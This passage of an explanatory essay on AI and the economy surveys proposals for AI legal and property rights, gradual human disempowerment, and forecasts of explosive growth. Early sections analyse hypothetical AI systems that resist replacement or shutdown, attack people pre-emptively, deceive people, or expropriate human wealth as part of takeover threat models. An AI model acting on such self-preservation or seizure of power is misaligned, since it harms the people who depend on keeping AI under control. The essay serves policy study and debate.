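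It would also become unclear what counts as consumption. In standard economics, production is valuable because people eventually consume what it yields. If AI systems owned capital and spent money on their own goals, Kulveit thinks economists should probably count that spending as consumption. Byrnes makes a similar point using slavery. National accounts would presumably treat food for slaves as an input to farming, like fuel for a tractor. If the slaves' legal status changed but their lives stayed the same, the food would count as consumption and GDP would jump. So if the law counted AI systems as consumers, measured consumption could be very high even if people got none of it.

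### Hanson's case for shared law

Hanson thinks people worry too much about AI systems' values and too little about the law they will live under. In *Prefer Law to Values* (2009), he asks readers to imagine having to move to another country. Most would want a place where their skills were useful, goods were cheap and they didn't have to fear theft or violence. They would not look for a country whose people were weak or stupid, or compare surveys of national values.

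He expects this reasoning to apply at first because people and AI systems would be useful partners. Later, when AI was vastly more capable, people would be more like retirees choosing where to live. They would have few skills to sell and would mainly need others to respect their savings. If AI systems kept the peace among themselves using the same law they applied to people, he thinks people's "retirement income" could buy them a comfortable place in a very rich world.

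Hanson's *Seek Peace, Not Values* responds to the philosopher David Chalmers's argument that people could not expect to survive in the long run if a powerful AI valued science, say, but was neutral about human existence. He argues that people already live in peace with foreigners whose values differ from theirs, through trade, contracts and treaties. He accepts that richer neighbours could outbid people for scarce things such as sea views, and that war and theft remain possible, but says that modest savings today and secure property could support many descendants. To make property more secure, he proposes that people and AI systems live intermingled, so that alliances cut across the two groups, and use the same institutions for disputes within each group and between them.

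*How do you tell what a superhuman AI's values are?* objects that sharing an AI's values would be far better than trading with it, if those values included wanting people to get what they want. Hanson could accept that and still prefer law as the more achievable aim. One of his readers raised a harder problem, arguing that fair markets have existed only where something stopped the most powerful from cheating, so the law Hanson wants would have to prevent any one AI from gaining overwhelming power. The foreigners in Hanson's comparison are also about as capable as the people who trade with them. AI systems strong enough to change the law whenever they liked would need a reason of their own to keep it.

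### Giving AI systems legal rights

In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), the lawyer Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein propose to create such a reason. They start from the fact that under present law an AI system is its developer's property. A company whose AI shares 40% of the company's goals will want to replace it with one that shares 80%. An AI with its own goals will try to prevent that, and people will then try harder to shut it down. The result is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by striking first even though both would prefer peace.

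The following payoffs are made up but have the right structure. The first number in each cell is what people get, and the second is what the AI gets.

| | AI keeps the peace | AI attacks |
|---|---|---|
| People keep the peace | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| People attack | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Each side scores one point more by attacking, whatever the other does. According to Salib and Goldstein, threatening the AI with punishment hardly helps, because it already expects people to switch it off. They don't think a right not to be shut down would be enough either. People couldn't credibly promise to honour that right as AI became more capable, and the right would benefit the AI only at people's expense.

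Salib and Goldstein would instead let AI systems make contracts, own property and sue for damages, as corporations can. An AI might then sell people a cancer treatment in return for computing power. Courts could enforce billions of small bargains like this, though not an agreement between humans and AIs not to destroy each other. Both sides would lose the gains from future bargains if they fought.

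Suppose trade adds 5 to each side's payoff from mutual peace, raising it from 3 to 8. Keeping the peace is now the best response to a peaceful opponent. Attacking is still the best response to an attack, so peace also requires trust. Each side should keep the peace if it thinks the other is more than 20% likely to do so. If trade adds only 1.5, that threshold rises to 67%. If trade adds less than 1, each side should attack whatever it expects the other to do.

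The proposal therefore works best while people have something valuable to sell. Salib and Goldstein think they will have it for longer than many expect, partly because of comparative advantage. But as the earlier wage examples show, a comparative advantage can be worth almost nothing once AI is cheap. The gains from trade would then be too small to prevent conflict.

Guive Assadi argues in *The case for AI property rights* that AI systems with property would protect human owners even if people had nothing left to sell. He asks why the other 49 American states don't expropriate Alaska, which has about $1 trillion of wealth, when they could do so by amending the constitution or winning a civil war. His main answer is that every other owner would fear being next, and people would stop investing. When the Bolsheviks nationalised industry and requisitioned crops between 1918 and 1921, the economy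 collapsed, and Lenin soon retreated from these policies.

If people owned 10% of all wealth and AI systems owned the rest, the AIs could each become about 11% richer by taking people's share and dividing it up. But if the precedent gave each AI more than a 10% chance of later losing everything, each would lose on average. If people owned only 0.1%, a risk of 0.1% would be enough to deter the AIs. The deterrent therefore gets stronger as people's share of wealth shrinks. It would fail, however, if the AIs were sure that expropriation would stop at people. Zvi expects this, and says that rulers have often taken the property of a rich but powerless group while respecting everyone else's.

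Assadi discusses three ways his argument could fail. A single AI might overtake everyone so quickly that it did not have to contend with other owners. He puts the chance of an explosion in software progress at 5–10%, well below the estimates from Forethought, because algorithms would have to improve without more chips or outside data. AI systems might also coordinate so well that they no longer needed property rules. Assadi doubts this because they would still hide information from each other and have trouble making credible commitments, even if they jointly built another AI to enforce their agreements. Finally, AI systems might agree to protect only their own property. He thinks this is more likely if people deny AI systems rights, and cites slave revolts that ended in massacres of free people, as in Haiti in 1804.

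He also expects rights to improve alignment, because if AI systems could keep their wages, developers would recover the cost of training only from systems that wanted to repay them. *Consider granting AIs freedom*, a related proposal, argues that legal freedom would also give AI systems less reason to deceive people. These incentives might help, but an AI could repay its developer for decades and still have aims that conflict with everyone else's. Rights would also let AI systems accumulate wealth that they could use to win a conflict later.

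### Displaced elites and conquered peoples

History offers examples for both sides of this dispute. They differ in who held force and who needed whom.

| Group | Who held force | Who needed the group | What happened to its property |
|---|---|---|---|
| British landowners, 19th century | Largely the landowners, through Parliament | Growing towns needed food from their land | They kept most of it |
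| Retired people in rich countries today | A state in which they can vote | Few need their work, but workers expect to retire too | They mostly keep their savings |
| Indian princes under British rule | Britain | Britain, which governed partly through them | Some kept their lands until 1948 |
| Cherokees, 1830s | The US government and settlers | Almost nobody, since settlers wanted their land | They lost their land |
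| Aboriginal Tasmanians, 19th century | British colonists | Almost nobody | They lost their land, and most died |

British landowners are the best example of a group that lost economic importance and stayed rich. They still dominated politics while rent's share of national income shrank, and the House of Lords could veto most laws until 1911. Russian landowners had no such protection after the revolution of 1917 and lost their estates within months. The British case therefore suggests that political power can outlast economic importance, but it gives little reason to expect wealth to survive the loss of both.

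Retired people are a better match for Hanson's argument, because they keep their property without commanding an army. Younger people could outvote and overpower them but don't, partly out of affection and partly because they will need the same rules when they are old. An AI will never become human, but it may expect newer systems to overtake it, which could give it a similar reason to protect owners who are no longer useful. This would work only if the newest systems also expected to be overtaken and couldn't find a rule that protected old AI systems but not people.

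Assadi thinks people exaggerate how much conquerors took. Even the Mongols and the conquistadors left the peoples they conquered some of their property. He regards the Cherokees' removal as a mistake rather than a rational policy. Thomas Jefferson had wanted them to adopt more efficient farming so they would need less land, but Andrew Jackson abandoned this approach because of racist ideology and because there were too few police to keep settlers out. Other tribes then had less reason to trust American promises, which made later wars more costly. He considers Tasmania the most plausible case of conquerors gaining from taking everything.

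The Cherokees didn't get their land back, despite the costs to the United States. Settlers' titles also stayed secure, so expropriation can stop at a boundary that everyone recognises, contrary to what Assadi's argument requires. Even Jefferson's policy would have left the Cherokees with much less land. A similarly restrained AI might leave people comfortable but with only a small part of what they own now.

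Assadi concludes that the danger is greatest when a weaker society suddenly meets a separate and much more powerful one. He expects AI to develop more gradually, within companies and legal systems that include people. The history of the Indian princes suggests that being part of a system helps people as long as its rulers find them useful. The princes kept their positions under Britain because they made India easier to govern, but most lost their power soon after independence. Developing within human institutions would give AI systems habits and contracts that invading settlers never had, but those institutions would still have to keep working after AI no longer depended on people.

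### Losing influence without a seizure

A reader of Byrnes's essay thought a takeover might never be necessary, because people could become a small and unimportant part of a world that AI systems run. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, call this gradual disempowerment. Each decision that leads to it may look sensible to whoever makes it. Companies replace workers and then managers because AI does the job better. Governments come to depend on taxes from AI profits instead of wages, so they have less reason to listen to citizens. AI systems also produce more of what people read and watch, which makes it harder for people to organise against the other changes.

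*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), a longer version of the argument, says this could happen without hostile AI or any single breakthrough. Kulveit and his co-authors don't think that making each AI do what its operator wants would be enough to prevent it. Many operators are companies and states, which have served people partly because they needed them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. Similarly, a culture that made people unable to work or support themselves could not last, but it might spread once machines did the work.

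In an interview, Rob Wiblin asked David Duvenaud, one of the co-authors, why human ownership isn't a strong protection, since people who own the AI systems would receive all the profits and become richer than ever. Duvenaud agreed that such protections were worth setting up, but he still sees a 70–80% chance that humanity loses much of what it values by 2100.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* develops the objection. People without wages would still have income from capital, and governments could tax any wages AI systems earned. Those wages might also be very low, since developers could keep making more copies. AI systems might produce most films and books, but people with money would still decide which ones sold. Most people could lose influence this way, according to the post, but it argues that the few dozen people running the leading states and AI companies would have no reason to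 lose control too if honest superhuman advisers could warn them. It estimates that the disempowerment of everyone, with alignment solved, is about ten times less likely than an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

Kulveit replied that this depends on what "aligned" means. If it means that an AI does roughly what its developer wants, he thinks gradual disempowerment is still likely. If it means that AI serves humanity's considered interests, he agrees that the problem mostly disappears, but that definition already covers most of what he worries about. The disagreement about the few dozen leaders remains. They could coordinate more easily than billions of people, but each would fear losing to the others if they kept slower human judgement in charge.

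The same post also tries to make the strongest case that everyone, including the leaders, loses influence. In this scenario, competition among many AI companies leads people to accept systems that partly pursue aims of their own. People prefer AI that flatters them, and come to see AI projects of no value to anyone as a reasonable use of resources. If people start with 90% of wealth and their wealth grows by 25% a year, while wealth that serves only AI projects grows by 30%, their share falls to 56% after fifty years and 15% after a century. This happens even though nobody takes anything from them and they are about 70,000 times richer after fifty years.

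This decline could be harmless if people's needs stayed cheap. It would be dangerous if AI projects bid up the price of land and energy faster than people's wealth grew, since everyone needs food and somewhere to live. Kulveit and his co-authors emphasise that human life takes substantial resources. A government that still answered to voters could reserve land and energy for people, much as Smith proposed, but Kulveit and his co-authors describe people gradually losing that kind of government too.

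A gradual process would give people more time to understand it and respond than a sudden takeover would. It might also provoke resistance. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises accounts of gradual disempowerment, including Kulveit's, for assuming uninterrupted technological progress. That is a strong assumption if millions of voters are losing their jobs, because they could elect governments that restrict AI. Their best chance would come early, while employers still needed workers and states still relied on taxes from wages, but many might not see a reason to act then.

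## What forecasts, markets and economic data show

Whether people would act in time depends partly on what warning they get. Informed people give estimates of the chance of explosive growth that differ by more than a factor of three, even when they assume the same technology, and no one can yet tell from the usual statistics who is right.

### The Besiroglu-Clancy debate

In *The Great Inflection?*, a 2023 debate, the economist Matt Clancy and Tamay Besiroglu, a researcher at MIT and Epoch AI, discussed what would happen if AI could do most or all of the work people do. They defined explosive growth as at least ten times the annual growth rate of the past century, lasting at least a decade. Clancy took this to mean income per person growing by 20% a year instead of 2%, which would fit about 90 years of ordinary progress into ten. Besiroglu put the chance of explosive growth at 65%, and Clancy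 put it at 10–20%.

Both estimates are conditional on the technology arriving. Besiroglu separately thought there was about an 80% chance that such AI would arrive this century, which makes his overall estimate about 52%. With the same 80%, Clancy's would be 8–16%, so the two would still be far apart even if they agreed on the chance of arrival.

Besiroglu argued mainly from a feedback loop in which output funds AI workers, who produce ideas. He added that growth has accelerated before, and that several East Asian economies reached double-digit rates while catching up. Clancy agreed that the loop was possible, but replied that nobody attributes those episodes to a sudden influx of intelligence, and that US growth had stayed steady through the spread of electricity and computers.

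Clancy used a simple version of Aghion, Jones and Jones's task model to explain why. Suppose research needs many different tasks, machines take over 1% of them each year, and every task needs 1% more work each year because ideas get harder to find. Displaced workers move to the remaining tasks, giving each about 1% more workers. This offsets the extra work needed, so growth stays at 2%. For growth to explode, machines have to take over tasks much faster or take over all of them.

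Besiroglu expected that, because firms can buy more computing power but can't buy more human ingenuity in the same way. Clancy answered that the large growth in AI computing power over the previous decade had not yet raised economic growth. He expected "a billion little bottlenecks" to slow AI's economic effects. Some jobs leave no written data, so a machine might have to learn them as slowly as an apprentice does. Crops take time to grow, and diseases take time to progress. New drugs and buildings need permits, and rival advertisers might use AI mainly to cancel out each other's efforts. Goods from industries without these bottlenecks would become cheap, and those industries would make up little of GDP.

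Besiroglu had already replied to many of these objections. He argued that engineers could test a hundred rocket designs at once instead of one a year, and that simulations could replace some experiments. He also doubted that regulation would hold for long, because the cost of training a given model was falling by about 60% a year. At that rate, a $100 million training run would cost about $10,000 ten years later.

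Clancy's best point was that these replies are plausible but speculative, and explosive growth needs many of them to be right. However, ordinary growth also requires a lot, because the bottlenecks would have to last for decades despite enormous incentives to remove them. By the end, Besiroglu thought any probability of explosive growth from 25% to 75% was reasonable. Alma Mater's *Why Economists and AI Experts Disagree About the Future* reports that he was still arguing for explosive growth in October 2025, when he ran the start-up Mechanize, but gives no new probability from him.

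### Nine objections and even odds

*Explosive growth from AI automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) uses a looser definition, which requires world output to rise at least 30% above its previous peak in one year, so a brief surge would count.

Such a surge might not require full automation. Suppose machines can do three quarters of all tasks in unlimited amounts, and the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5. Output would rise fourfold under Jones and Tonetti's formula for weak links, and sixteenfold under Erdil and Besiroglu's, which allows workers and equipment to move to the remaining quarter of tasks, quadrupling the effort on each. Growth would be explosive if the sixteenfold rise took ten years, but only 3.5% a year if it took 80. The growth rate therefore depends heavily on the pace of automation and on how easily workers can change occupations, for example from programming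 to nursing.

Erdil and Besiroglu also calculate that for accumulation alone to produce 30% growth, the hardware and electricity needed to match one average US worker must cost less than $150,000 × s^(10/7), where s is the share of output people save. At their estimate of $15,000, saving 20% is enough. If imitating a brain takes ten times as much computation, which is within the range of estimates they cite, the economy would have to save all its output. Cheaper chips would lower the required saving rate, but the estimate leaves out the cost of robots, which would raise it.

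They then consider nine objections. They think it "unlikely" that regulation, scarce land or energy, slow automation, alignment problems or faulty statistics would prevent explosive growth, and "very unlikely" that disappointing research, a preference for human-made goods or physical limits would. They give little weight to the precedent of earlier technologies. On regulation, they note that England banned skilled workers from emigrating and banned machinery exports during the Industrial Revolution, but people smuggled out workers, machines and blueprints anyway.

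Even if each of nine obstacles is unlikely to stop explosive growth, at least one of them may well do so. If "unlikely" means 15%, "very unlikely" means 5%, and the obstacles are independent, there is only a 36% chance that none of them stops it. Erdil and Besiroglu think the obstacles are correlated, which raises that chance, because an intelligence that could get around one bottleneck could probably get around others. They put explosive growth this century, given AGI, at about as likely as not, and call estimates below 20% unreasonably low. Clancy's range is just below 20%. The correlation also gives his view some support, since many of the obstacles would hold at once if intelligence turned out to be less useful than its advocates expect.

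### What economists and AI experts forecast

The largest recent survey on growth produced much lower forecasts. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026), a project of the Forecasting Research Institute and the Chicago Fed, surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts from companies and policy organisations, 38 superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions) and 401 members of the public between October 2025 and February 2026. Participants forecast US growth overall and in a "rapid" scenario, where by 2030 AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks and does them as cheaply and reliably.

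| Median forecast of annual GDP growth | 2025–29, overall | 2025–29, rapid AI | 2045–49, overall | 2045–49, rapid AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| General public | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

For comparison, US growth averaged 4.1% from 1951 to 1973. In the rapid scenario, the median economist gave growth in the late 2040s a 10% chance of exceeding 7%, and the median AI expert gave it a 10% chance of exceeding 9.3%. Growth of 30% was far above what the typical participant in any group considered likely.

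The economists took the technology seriously, on average giving moderate or rapid progress a 61% chance, including 14% for the rapid scenario. But they expected firms to adopt AI slowly, as firms did with electricity and personal computers, and they expected an ageing population, lower immigration and shortages of energy and chips to offset part of the gain. In the rapid scenario, the median economist still expects labour to earn 45% of income in 2050, so most of them seem to picture an economy where tasks done by people still limit output. The scenario allows this because it covers "most" tasks, not all.

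The survey has some limitations. Only about 3% of the experts whom Karger and colleagues contacted completed it, and it took eight hours on average. Karger and colleagues acknowledge that the past growth rates shown prominently on the screen may have anchored the answers. The sample may also have missed people in the AI industry with the most extreme expectations.

At Stanford, Besiroglu contrasted a survey of leading growth economists with the views of Paul Christiano. Most of the economists were 90% confident that growth would stay between 1% and 4% a year over the coming century. According to Alma Mater, Christiano gives a 40% chance that a Dyson sphere, a structure around the Sun that captures most of its energy, will exist by 2040.

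### Whether people disagree about AI or about its effects

Some disagreements about AI's economic effects are mostly about how capable the technology will become. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* compares Acemoglu's estimate that AI will raise US productivity by 0.71% over ten years with Korinek's scenarios of up to 18% growth a year, which would multiply output by about five over the same period. Korinek assumes AGI in his highest-growth scenario and Acemoglu does not, so each could be right under his own assumptions.

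Cunningham (2025) collected published forecasts in *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* and concluded that people usually disagree much more about how fast AI will improve than about the economics.

Karger and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion when they broke down the spread in economists' forecasts of GDP growth for 2030. About 84% of the spread came from each economist's own uncertainty, 16% from economists expecting different growth in the same scenario, and only 0.3% from economists giving the scenarios different probabilities.

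The 0.3% is so small partly because most economists think rapid AI progress would add less than one percentage point to growth. If one economist gives the rapid scenario a 20% chance and another gives it 7%, their overall growth forecasts differ by only about 0.1 points. If both expected 30% growth under rapid progress, the same disagreement would separate their forecasts by more than three points. Disagreement about capabilities therefore affects growth forecasts far more among people who expect capable AI to transform the economy than among those who don't.

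Participants might also have imagined different technologies from the same scenario. Those whose written answers departed from it mostly assumed faster progress in AI's cognitive abilities and slower progress in robotics, but Karger and colleagues doubt that this explains much of the spread. They also compared their results with those of a separate expert panel from February 2026, which gave the rapid scenario a higher probability but made very similar economic forecasts. News of better AI may therefore have little effect on economists' growth forecasts unless it also changes their views on adoption and bottlenecks.

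### Interest rates as a forecast

Unlike survey participants, bond traders lose money when they are wrong. In 2023, the economists Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish proposed using long-term real interest rates (rates after inflation) to infer what investors expect from AI. People who expect to be far richer in twenty years have little reason to save now, and those who expect to die before then have even less. If either belief were common, people would save less and real rates would rise. Share prices are harder to interpret because a boom would raise them and a catastrophe would lower them. The economists concluded that investors did not expect transformative AI, safe or unsafe, within about thirty years.

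In a standard formula, the real interest rate is the sum of people's impatience, the annual risk that everyone dies, and consumption growth multiplied by a measure of how quickly extra consumption loses value. If impatience is 1%, the measure is one and the risk is zero, steady growth of 2% gives a real rate of 3%. With the same values, if everyone were certain of twenty more years of 2% growth followed by ten years of 30% growth, a thirty-year bond would need a real yield of about 12%.

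A small chance of the same boom would barely show in the yield. If people thought the boom had a 10% chance, the yield would rise from 3% to 3.3%. A 10% chance of human extinction within the thirty years would have about the same effect. In both cases the bond is worth as much as before in the other 90% of futures, so its price can't fall by more than 10%. Even a 50% chance of the boom would raise the yield only to about 5%.

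Thirty-year inflation-protected US government bonds yielded slightly less than zero at the end of 2021, more than 1.5% a year later, and around 2.5% for much of 2025. Most of the rise came in 2022, when the Federal Reserve was raising rates to fight inflation. ChatGPT was not released until the end of November that year. Government borrowing and the savings of an ageing population also affect long-term rates. Borrowing to build data centres could raise them too, even if AI later disappointed.

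A yield of around 2.5% is good evidence that traders did not confidently expect explosive growth within a few decades. The yield can't show whether they gave such growth a 10% chance or none, because rates ordinarily change by more than a 10% chance would move them. Traders could also be wrong, and those who expect a catastrophe have little reason to bet on it, since they could not spend the winnings.

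The formula also assumes that extra consumption loses value as people get richer. Philip Trammell told Epoch AI that new goods, such as immortality pills, could reverse this. If people expected such goods, they might save more to afford them, and fast growth would then raise interest rates by less than the test predicts.

### Productivity, investment and adoption

The survey by Karger and colleagues also provides recent values for several US series and the median economist's forecasts for them.

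| | Recent value | 2030, overall | 2030, rapid AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDP growth (five-year average) | 2.4% | 2.5% | 3.3% |
| TFP growth (five-year average) | 1.0% | 1.2% | 2.0% |
| Growth of labour productivity | 1.9% | 2.0% | 3.2% |
| Labour share of income | 55.5% | 54.3% | 52.0% |
| Work hours that use generative AI | 3.4% (2024) | 10.1% | 24.2% |
| AI's share of US electricity use | 1% (2024) | 4.0% | 7.4% |

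Other measures of the labour share are higher, including the 60% that Korinek and colleagues use, so the direction of change is more informative than the level.

If Acemoglu is right, AI's contribution to TFP growth will be too small to distinguish from normal variation. The median economist's overall forecast implies a rise of about 0.2 points by 2030, compared with roughly 0.65 points from information technology in the late 1990s. Besiroglu's view doesn't require much more than that by 2030, because in the debate he expected the main wave of automation around the middle of the century. Weak productivity growth over the next few years would therefore be evidence against an explosion by 2030, but not against one in 2045.

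A sudden change could also follow a long period in which economic data show little effect from AI, because AI may save little time until it can do neighbouring tasks together, as in Demirer and colleagues' model. Trammell gives an example from Pamela Mishkin of OpenAI, who had to email him and then discuss the email with him on a call. A language model could have written the email, but she would have had to learn what it said before the call, so writing it herself was quicker. AI that could also handle the call would replace her work on both tasks at once.

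Investment has already grown a great deal. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together spent $448 billion on capital investment in 2025, according to an Epoch estimate that Karger and colleagues cite. That equals about 1.5% of US GDP, although some of the money was spent abroad or on things unrelated to AI. The four companies other than Oracle planned to spend about $725 billion in 2026, up 77% from $410 billion in 2025, Tom's Hardware reported in 2026.

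GDP includes a data centre when companies build it, before it has made anyone more productive. The planned increase in this spending for 2026 is about 1% of US GDP, though the effect on GDP would be smaller because imported chips don't count towards it. A year or two of faster GDP growth could therefore come entirely from construction. Total factor productivity (TFP) is a better test because it subtracts the contribution of the new capital.

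Spending can't keep growing at 77% a year for long in an economy that grows at 2–3%. It would exceed today's US GDP within seven years. Most views therefore imply a slowdown in investment, and only people who expect explosive growth soon can expect the boom to continue near this rate. For that to happen, revenue from customers would have to replace investors' money. Trammell points out that this may be difficult because customers switch quickly when a rival releases a better model, leaving each developer little time to recover its costs.

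Adoption figures are weaker evidence for deciding between the views. Firms would use a cheap assistant widely even if it saved them only a little time, so Acemoglu's forecast is compatible with a rapid rise in AI use. A more informative measure would be how much of a task people hand over to AI, such as the share of Anthropic's research that Claude leads.

Profits are also ambiguous evidence. Nvidia's revenue shows that customers are spending heavily on chips, but not that they earn the money back. If AI raised profits at the firms that use it, that would be good evidence of real gains. If it didn't, competition might have passed the gains on to customers, as Nordhaus found for most earlier innovations. One would then expect prices to fall and productivity to rise while profits stayed ordinary. If AI weren't useful, profits would also be ordinary, but productivity wouldn't rise.

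### What GDP would record

Byrnes claims that AI could change the world beyond recognition while measured GDP growth stays modest. This is possible because GDP growth is roughly an average of each industry's growth, weighted by its share of spending. If an industry starts with 2% of spending and doubles its output every year, but its price falls so fast that its share of spending halves every year, it adds 2 points to GDP growth in the first year, 1 in the second and half a point in the third. After ten years it produces about a thousand times as much, but has added only about 4% to GDP.

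That small number may be right. If people spend less on something as it gets cheaper, they probably don't place much value on having more of it. Erdil and Besiroglu show that in a standard model with a fixed set of goods, GDP rises exactly in step with a measure of how well off consumers are.

Trammell objects that the set of goods doesn't stay fixed. He told Epoch AI that real GDP "is not a quantity", because no single number can describe a change in many different goods. Suppose an economy produces 100 loaves at $1 each and one computer at $100. Later it produces 100 loaves and 100 computers, all at $1 each. Output has risen about fiftyfold at the old prices but has roughly doubled at the new ones. US statisticians take the geometric average of two such figures, which here gives a tenfold rise. They also compare neighbouring years, so that prices change less between them. But if nobody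 could buy a computer in the first year, it has no old price, and people might not give it up for any number of loaves.

Measured growth can be too low if AI mainly invents things that people value far more than anything they could buy before. It can also be too high, as in Trammell's example of an economy that only produces more horses.

Erdil and Besiroglu doubt that such errors could hide an explosion. Early estimates of US GDP have not been systematically too low, and one study they cite found that counting free online content would have added only about 0.03 percentage points a year to US growth between 1995 and 2014. They also expect statistical agencies to have larger budgets and better tools in an economy with advanced AI. Errors could overstate growth as well as understate it, so even someone who is sure that growth won't explode should allow for the possibility that official figures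 will show an explosion.

Others reply to Byrnes that if AI transformed most industries, real GDP would show it. This is convincing as long as those industries keep a substantial share of spending. If industries with half of all spending doubled their output in a year, they would add about 50 percentage points to growth. The exception would be an economy where almost all spending moved to services that people want other people to provide. Erdil and Besiroglu consider a fairly extreme version of this case, in which humans must always do a quarter of tasks and the elasticity of substitution is one third. Output still rises eightfold, which would be explosive growth if it took less than about eight years but would be easy to overlook if it took eighty.

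GDP counts investment as well as consumption, so machines that mostly built more machines would also raise measured GDP, at least while statisticians could observe and price what they built. If they couldn't, energy use and chip production would still show a physical transformation. Erdil and Besiroglu say that both, along with military strength, could grow explosively even if GDP did not.
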